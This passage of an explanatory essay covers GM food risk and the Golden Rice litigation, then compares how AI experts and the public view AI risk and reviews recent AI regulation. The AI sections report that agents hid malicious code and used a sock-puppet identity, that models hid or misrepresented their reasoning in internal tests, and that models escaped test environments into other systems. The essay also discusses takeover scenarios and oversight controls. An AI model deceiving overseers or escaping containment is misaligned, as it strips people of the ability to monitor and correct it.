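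Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on the Cambridge review board in 1976, reported with Tim Schwab in 2017 that six of the committee's 20 members had financial conflicts of interest that the published report did not disclose. Such ties are a reason to check the committee's conclusion against work by people without them. The European Commission, which had no obvious reason to favour American seed companies, had reached a similar conclusion in 2010 after summarising more than 130 publicly funded research projects.

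These reviews cover the foods that companies have sold. They support most scientists' confidence that today's GM food is safe to eat, but they cannot show that every future modification will be safe.

### Do opponents care about the risks?

Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin argued in 2016 that good evidence of safety would not change many Americans' minds about GM food, because their opposition did not rest only on a belief that it was dangerous. They surveyed 1,022 people chosen to match the population in age, sex and income, and 64% opposed GM food. Of these opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers called this group, about 45% of the whole sample, moral absolutists.

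The absolutists were more easily disgusted in general and felt more disgust at the idea of people eating GM food. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions after the researchers controlled for people's views of the risks and benefits. On this account, people make claims about risk partly to defend a feeling they already have.

Edward Royzman, Corey Cusimano and colleagues disagreed, arguing in a series of papers that opponents mostly do judge GM food by its consequences. Someone asked to imagine that the risks are minor may not believe it, and may answer based on how risky she thinks the food really is. They also argued that what people report as disgust at a new technology may be closer to fear.

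The 1986 survey gives Royzman's side some support. Fewer than one in ten respondents disapproved of disease-resistant crops when asked to assume no direct risk to humans, and respondents were no more likely to call gene splicing wrong than crossbreeding. But approving of a crop in principle is easier than eating it, and thirty years of controversy may have created moral objections that few Americans had in 1986. I would not treat the 45% as a reliable count of people no evidence could persuade. The study does show that many opponents say they would refuse the trade that the technology's defenders usually offer, large benefits for small risks.

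### What strong opponents know

Philip Fernbach, Nicholas Light and colleagues, including the three researchers who wrote the 2016 study, published *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* in 2019. They asked about 500 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it. They then gave them a true-or-false science test that included questions about genetics. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the better they thought they understood it and the lower they tended to score.

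The researchers found a similar pattern in samples from the United States, France and Germany, and when they asked about gene therapy, a medical use of genetic engineering. They did not find it for climate change, where attitudes depend much more on political identity.

The test was mostly about general science, which weakens what looks like strong support for the deficit model. It did not measure knowledge of seed contracts, weed resistance or the history of BSE, which an opponent might reasonably consider more relevant than the size of an electron. The Cumbrian sheep farmers might have done badly on a physics test and still been right about their sheep. The study also measured people's knowledge and views at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether ignorance leads to opposition or whether something else, such as distrust of scientists, leads to both.

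An experiment by Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues, also from 2019, is better evidence that knowledge matters. Students who spent five weeks learning the science behind GM food became more positive about it and more willing to eat it. But Fernbach's result suggests why this is hard to repeat outside a classroom, since people who already think they understand a subject have little reason to sign up for lessons. Unlike these students, the strongest opponents may also not trust the teacher.

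### Europe's law on new techniques

Gene editing has made Europe's focus on method harder to defend. A breeder can use CRISPR to change a few letters of a plant's own DNA, without adding a gene from another species. Breeders have long produced changes of the same kind by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which alters DNA at random. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules covered gene-edited plants but exempted plants bred with these older methods.

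It took about eight years to change this. The European Parliament and the national governments reached a provisional deal in December 2025, and Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, identifies the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1388. The law creates two categories of plants made with "new genomic techniques" (NGTs).

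NGT-1 plants have a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials confirm this, the law treats them like conventional plants. All other NGT plants are in the second category, NGT-2, and still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the GM rules. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, which reprints Parliament's announcement, calls this a shift towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how breeders made them. The rules will apply from 2028, two years after the regulation takes effect.

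A drought-tolerant maize with a few small edits could therefore reach farmers without the GM procedure. Maize with an equally small edit to tolerate a weedkiller would still have to go through it, because Parliament insisted on keeping herbicide-tolerant and insecticidal plants out of NGT-1. That exception reflects an old objection to Monsanto's soybeans, that the crop helps to sell the chemical, and has little to do with how breeders made the plant.

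Ownership also remained in dispute to the end. According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), companies can patent plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs), with safeguards meant to keep them affordable and accessible to farmers. Thirty food and farming organisations welcomed the law, according to *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) from ISAAA, a non-profit that promotes biotech crops. Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Food from NGT-1 plants will need no GM label, so on this point Europe has moved towards the American rules of the 1990s. Regnault-Roger and colleagues regard the law as a step forward but complain that it still offers no route for gene-edited animals or microbes.

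### Golden Rice in court

Golden Rice has added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The government's Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) developed a local version for people whose diet contains too little of the vitamin. *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* records that PhilRice received a permit for field trials in May 2019 and one for commercial planting in July 2021. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had also judged Golden Rice to be as safe as ordinary rice.

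Golden Rice avoids two of the complaints about Monsanto's soybeans, because it is meant to benefit the people who eat it and its inventors license it freely. *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms* (2026), a scientific review, reports that 133 Nobel laureates urged Greenpeace in 2016 to stop campaigning against it. But Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a Philippine network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups, continued to oppose it. According to *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts*, they and other groups had been fighting GM crops in the Philippines since 2002. They had won once, in December 2015, when the Philippine Supreme Court stopped field tests of GM crops, but the court reversed itself the next year, as ISAAA's *USDA GAIN Releases Philippine Biotechnology Update* (2016) reports.

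On 17 April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit for Golden Rice. It also stopped work on Bt eggplant, which contains a bacterial protein that kills an insect pest. The court relied on the constitutional right to health and on protecting the environment, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*. It cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. In August it dropped one part of its order out of concern for due process, according to the Inquirer, but kept the ban on planting the two crops. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court.

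The appeal was still undecided in early December 2025, and the halt remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The 2026 review mentions no later ruling.

No food, including ordinary rice, could meet a standard of full certainty. The standard also covers only the possible harm from planting Golden Rice, not the harm to children who go without vitamin A. The court's defenders can answer that judges were protecting people from a decision by the agencies that promote the crop, and that PhilRice could have looked for other ways to improve diets. Those are fair arguments for closer oversight, but weaker ones for a complete halt.

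We can't infer from the lawsuit what most Filipinos think. Farmers there were growing GM maize on 741,000 hectares by February 2025, but they have not had GM rice long enough to show whether they want it. In a survey of 333 adults, reported in ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026), willingness to eat Golden Rice was most closely linked to reliable information and to being able to find the rice in shops, which people can no longer do because of the halt.

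Companies that sell GM seed have also tried to reach the judges. In September 2025, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, ISAAA and the seed company Bayer CropScience held a workshop for more than 100 judges, academics and regulators. A second workshop, in autumn 2026, included representatives of the Supreme Court and a visit to a seed plant, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). Judges need to understand the science, but if one side of a dispute teaches it to them, the other side is unlikely to accept a later ruling as legitimate.

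In April 2026 Philippine regulators approved another GM rice for commercial planting, this time with extra iron and zinc. PhilRice developed it with the International Rice Research Institute. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that MASIPAG wants an immediate suspension and publication of the safety documents. One of its officers warns that corporate-owned crops will replace traditional seed and trap small farmers in debt, although public and non-profit institutes developed this rice. MASIPAG also argues that poor nutrition comes from poverty, rising prices and falling real wages, and that the government should address those instead. PhilRice still has to register the varieties and test how much they improve nutrition before farmers can plant the rice widely.

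## Whether AI experts really fear AI more than the public does

AI has a reputation for frightening experts more than the public, the reverse of GM food. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a treaty, collects similar warnings. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put it at 10–25%.

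Such people are prominent but few. O'Donovan and colleagues, looking for AI researchers to survey, found 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to a single online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. A few hundred signatures can't show what a group of that size thinks. Surveys can do better, but their results seem to conflict because the pollsters asked different questions.

### General concern about AI

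The most careful comparison is a US study by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) for Pew Research Center, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, between August and October. Of the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. Among the experts, 76% thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

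Most of the experts were men, and men are more hopeful about AI, but this explains little of the gap. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women among the public. If half of the experts had been women, the experts' overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still almost three times the public's.

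In Germany, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) got a similar result in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, using a method derived from the psychometric studies of the 1970s. They gave 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic specialists short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as create many jobs or come to see humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. On average, the specialists thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did.

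The specialists saw less risk than the public did, and they also gave it less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgments. The researchers calculated that risk counted a third as much as benefit for the specialists and half as much for the public.

In the University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 9% of the researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the UK public in a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. Fewer than 1% of the researchers, but 36% of the public, did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives. The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries and answered a year later, though those in Britain did not differ much from the rest.

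Newer surveys also find the public more pessimistic than people who work on AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025, most of them in Europe. Among the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of the practitioners. For its future effect, the figures were 77% and 51%. The researchers recruited people through mailing lists, social media and a website for exchanging survey responses, so the percentages may not hold for either group at large. Even so, about half of these practitioners expected their field to do harm overall, a much gloomier result than Pew's.

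The most recent comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members make forecasts about AI in monthly surveys. The panel includes experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including people from industry and universities. In April and May 2026, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42% of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

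The experts' figure is almost the same as Pew's, but the public's is more than twice Pew's. People who agree to make forecasts about AI may be keener on it than other Americans. That seems likelier than Americans having warmed to AI since 2024, because Pew had found concern growing since 2021. Either way, the experts were still more hopeful than the public.

### The researchers' 5%

The evidence that AI experts fear AI comes mainly from surveys that ask for a probability. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best known of these in 2023, surveying 2,778 researchers who had contributed to major AI conferences and journals. In one question, they asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%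 among the 1,321 people who answered.

The mean is so much higher because some people gave very high answers. Five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would produce exactly these two figures. The median is therefore the better guide to the typical researcher, while the mean reflects an alarmed minority. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

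O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their main worry and got a very different picture. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, while 10.6% were about malicious use, 9.9% about misuse and 8.8% about misinformation. Another 4% were about keeping AI under human control, and 1% about humans losing the power to make decisions. Together, extinction and loss of control made up at most 8.4% of the answers. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was similar in universities and companies.

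The London team thinks Grace and her colleagues asked the wrong question. It points out that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk, and it objects to assuming that expertise in AI enables researchers to predict its consequences. The second objection is good because nobody has had feedback on a forecast of human extinction.

But asking for a single main worry hides a person's other worries. Suppose a researcher thinks AI will probably cure diseases and make her better off. She puts the chance of extinction at 5%, but she worries most about criminals using AI for fraud, because she is certain that will happen. Without contradicting herself, she could tell Pew that she is more excited than concerned, tell the London team that benefits outweigh risks and that malicious use worries her most, and give the median estimate of extinction risk in the 2023 survey.

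Many researchers seem to have both high hopes for AI and serious fears about it. O'Donovan and colleagues report a survey in which Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how much risk and benefit they saw. Among the scientists, 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 9.5% of the scientists and 25.3% of the public were sceptical. If the sceptics are people who saw high risks and few benefits, as the label suggests, then 50.4% of the scientists and 46.5% of the public saw high risks. The two groups would then be about equally likely to see high risks, and would differ mainly in whether they also expected high benefits.

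### How bad, and how soon

Estimates of catastrophe also depend on how it is defined. In May and June 2026, the forecasting panel considered an event in which AI causes more than 10% of the world's population to die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this a 2% chance of happening by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid case, AI would match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

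The panel's experts may be underestimating that speed. In the spring, they forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecast was tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research organisation METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If progress keeps exceeding the forecasts, the 10% estimate is more relevant.

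Specialists in AI risk give much higher probabilities for lesser disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in late 2025. The survey had three anonymous rounds, and between rounds the experts could read one another's ratings and reasons. Assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

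A catastrophe in that study could mean either more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. The figures are also means, which a few very worried people can pull up. The study therefore does not show that these specialists in AI's harms expected mass death by 2030, but they do think serious harms are close, even if governments and companies take sensible precautions. With such precautions, the figure for dangerous capabilities was 12%.

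Experts disagree so widely about existential risk that an average of their estimates is more misleading than informative. The Forecasting Research Institute once brought together 22 people who disagreed about it. The concerned group, all of them specialists, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the estimates of well-known figures, which run from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These figures' estimates are not all comparable, since some are for extinction and others for a permanent loss of human power.

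Part of this disagreement may come from who enters the field. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, 42% of the specialists had been to meetings of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a threat to humanity. People may have become specialists because they already feared AI, in which case their estimates are weaker evidence that studying the subject makes people afraid.

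### What the public thinks about extinction

These estimates are hard to compare with the public's because people's answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording. In a survey of the public from the same tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% with one phrasing and about one in 15 million with another. Comparing either number directly with the 5% from AI researchers would be a mistake.

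Pollsters more often ask whether a disaster is possible than how likely it is. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. A researcher who gives extinction a 1% chance would also have to agree with that, so a large majority doesn't show that the public is more afraid than experts.

When people name their own worries, extinction is no more prominent among the public than among researchers. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of Americans by Jamie Elsey and David Moss, in which most people worried more about concrete problems such as losing jobs. Losing control of AI, however, was a leading fear in the public's own descriptions of its risks, which Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, discussed with the podcaster Rob Wiblin in September 2025. Another was that AI would erode human abilities, such as thinking for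 oneself. A notable share of the answers mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

On that evidence the public may fear loss of control at least as much as researchers do, since so few in the London survey mentioned it. But the two groups may mean different things by loss of control. A safety researcher means a system that resists being switched off, while someone answering a Pew question may mean that or being refused a loan by a company's software with nobody to appeal to.

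People can also expect less danger than experts do and still be less willing to accept it. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The researchers supplied these probabilities, so the answers measure how much risk people would tolerate rather than how much they expect. It is also easy to support a delay in a survey, where respondents don't have to give anything up. Still, researchers who put the risk at 5% and keep working on AI have accepted a risk that most of these Australians would wait ten years to reduce.

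The forecasting panel gives the clearest case in which experts expect more harm than the public. Its members estimated the probability that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% for the experts, 70% for the superforecasters and 35% for the public. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

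The difference probably arises because the public expects less of AI altogether. The panel used a ten-point scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is one of the century, such as electricity. On average, the experts expected AI to reach 8.06 by 2040, and the public expected 7.25. The experts also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2030, seven years earlier than the public did. Someone who thinks of AI as a nuisance that takes jobs and spoils conversation may dislike it intensely without imagining that it could bring down a power grid.

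Some members of the public are far more afraid than most researchers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey and gave a mean probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe loss of power. They had chosen to attend, so they may not represent the wider public.

### Alarms from inside the companies

Some of the starkest warnings came in November 2026, after all of these surveys had closed. Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He opened a series of three public lectures in Toronto by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano meant AI systems would be making the decisions that matter on Earth, and trying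 to stop them would be as hopeless as one person trying to stop the American military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

An OpenAI board member put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If the yearly risk stayed at that level, the risk over three years would be about 27%. That is far above any of the forecasting panel's estimates, although a takeover would not have to kill a tenth of humanity.

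The host, Geoffrey Hinton, won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he admits that for most of his career he assumed networks smarter than people would be a good thing. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to control it. His change of mind matters as evidence because he wasn't already afraid of AI when he entered the field.

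Christiano also cited a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public software site. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second identity to argue that the code was reasonable.

Later that month, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful models. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden or misrepresented their reasoning. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put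 profit first.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither spokesperson denied the employees' account. But "many" is imprecise, and the people who talk to a reporter about internal debates are probably not a random sample of the staff.

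The surveys have the opposite weakness, because they mostly reach people who have never used the models in question. In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Like the biologists at Cold Spring Harbor in 1971, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI know about work that outsiders cannot see. Being close to that work may make them less certain that it is safe, as MacKenzie's certainty trough predicts, but outsiders cannot easily check whether their doubts are justified.

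### Which experts, and which fears

Whether experts or the public worry more depends on the harm, as it did with nanotechnology. The first five rows of this table come from Pew's 2024 surveys. The last three come from Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University that put similar questions to a representative sample of Americans and to a group of technology experts. The experts were not a scientific sample, so their figures are less reliable.

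| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Very or extremely concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Very or extremely concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Expect AI to mean fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Expect a mostly negative effect on wealth inequality by 2040 | 70% | 37% |
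| Expect a mostly negative effect on politics and elections by 2040 | 67% | 51% |
| Expect a mostly negative effect on privacy by 2040 | 79% | 66% |

The public is more worried about what AI will do to people's own work and relationships, while the experts in the Elon group were more worried about its effects on society as a whole. The experts were more likely than the public to expect truck drivers to lose their jobs, although they were much less worried about job losses in general. The experts may think new jobs will replace the old ones, or they may not expect to lose their own.

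Where experts work also affects what they fear. Among Pew's experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private companies. In the London survey, researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about the risks. The reports from Anthropic and OpenAI are more striking as a result, since staff there have the same financial reasons to be optimistic. The contrast also suggests that the views of industry researchers in general are a poor guide to what employees at the leading companies think.

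The experts who fear AI more than the public does are therefore specialists in AI risk, an alarmed minority of researchers, and an unknown number of employees at the leading companies. Their distinctive fears are that AI systems will escape human control and that people will use AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The typical AI researcher worries less about AI in general than the typical citizen does, though the researcher probably sees a small but real chance of a disaster that most citizens seldom think about.

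The last of these surveys closed on 10 June 2026, so they cannot show whether the events of the autumn have moved ordinary researchers closer to Christiano's view. Until then, experts' views had been changing slowly. From summer 2025 to spring 2026, the experts on the forecasting panel raised their average estimate of AI's importance by only 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, and about three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within a point of their earlier forecast.

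## How AI experts' warnings have become rules

The biologists' letter of July 1974 led to federal guidelines in under two years, because the NIH funded most of the research. No agency had similar control over AI in 2023, because private investors paid for the largest models. A warning could therefore become a rule only if the companies bound themselves to it or a legislature passed a law. Both have happened since, though the laws require much less than the people who issued the warnings wanted.

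### Letters and promises

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2017 meeting on AI at Asilomar, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter also called for outside audits, a dedicated regulator, tracking of large computing clusters, a way to mark AI-generated content, and liability for harm. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. The 1974 moratorium had come from people who were doing the experiments, whereas the heads of the companies training the largest models did not sign the 2023 letter. In May they signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, which called for no specific measures.

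In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies to make their AI products safe before release, according to Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). They agreed to let outsiders test their models, to protect the models from theft and to develop ways of showing that content was AI-generated. Eight more companies joined in September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises "an important bridge to government action".

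That October, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the United States had no federal rule of this kind when the states began to legislate.

### Three laws

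California's first attempt at such a law, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire independent auditors every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them.

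Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It doesn't require audits or a shutdown capability. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and a report with each new model, and they must tell the state about serious incidents. They may not punish employees who report dangers. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul had amended to resemble California's law.

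The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in 2021, before the experts' warnings, and the proposal had no duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added these duties after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for "systemic" risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

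| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million a year for most duties | $500 million a year | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
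| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

A company with revenue of €20 billion could owe €600 million in Europe, and $1 million for a violation in California.

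The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the fines. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. California requires a report if somebody dies or is injured after a developer loses control of a model, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that hurt and deceived nobody would probably not have to be reported, even though it is an early sign of what the people behind the 2023 letters feared, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed their incidents anyway.

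### Whose worries became law

Much of SB 53 came from people who had warned about catastrophe, and some of it came from AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published plans for handling dangerous capabilities in 2023. The law's whistleblower protection echoes a June 2024 letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, which excludes almost everything that ordinary people mention when pollsters ask about AI.

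Legislators dealt with those concerns separately. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, of people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. The House had passed it by 409 votes to 2. California adopted rules for companion chatbots in October 2025, after parents blamed chatbots for their children's suicides. Operators must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and must remind children every three hours to take a break.

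Legislators have done much less about jobs, which worry the public far more than they worry experts. On the day he signed the chatbot law, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Few people defend deepfakes or harm to children, and both have identifiable victims, while a rule about jobs would restrict every employer that uses AI.

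The laws on deepfakes and children forbid certain acts or require specific safeguards, while California's frontier law mostly requires companies to write a plan for managing risks and follow it. It takes this approach because in 2025 nobody could say what a safe frontier model was. This is weaker than the NIH's 1976 guidelines, which specified the containment an experiment needed.

### The accord

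By the summer of 2026 AI systems were escaping from tests often enough to worry the White House. Trump had signed an order on 2 June that set up a voluntary process for the government to review frontier models, but the administration kept the details confidential. On 9 September advocacy groups asked him to publish the details in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

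On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. According to Mascellino, each company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
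- a separate internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them

The accord creates no legal duty, though it leaves room for laws later. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the accord a formal adoption of industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said it was only "a start".

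The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable that the companies had accepted. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company must form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan notes that the companies did not agree on when the auditors must finish their work.

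In 2023, five of the six companies had already promised outside testing, so the main additions are the board committee and the dates. An auditor could be useful even without a law, since an unfavourable report would be hard for a board to ignore. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, writes the standards the auditor will apply, and has not promised to publish the findings.

### A bill from Anthropic

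Two federal bills would replace AI companies' voluntary promises with legal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The other bill is a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which Politico published in October. Both would require outside evaluators to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk, and both would override state frontier AI laws such as California's and New York's, but not state child-safety laws.

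Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that laboratories could pay their evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and that evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

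*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the harshest reading of the bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, so the lawyer Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audit at the lowest price. The court would weigh the harm of blocking a model to the developer and the public, but the draft does not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. State courts and legislatures could no longer suspend a model over catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not set standards, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

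Governments normally bear this kind of burden of proof when they want to stop someone from selling a product. It works badly for AI if dangerous behaviour appears suddenly, because there may be little time left for a hearing once an official can show that a disaster is imminent. Hashim does think the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and AI that does AI research.

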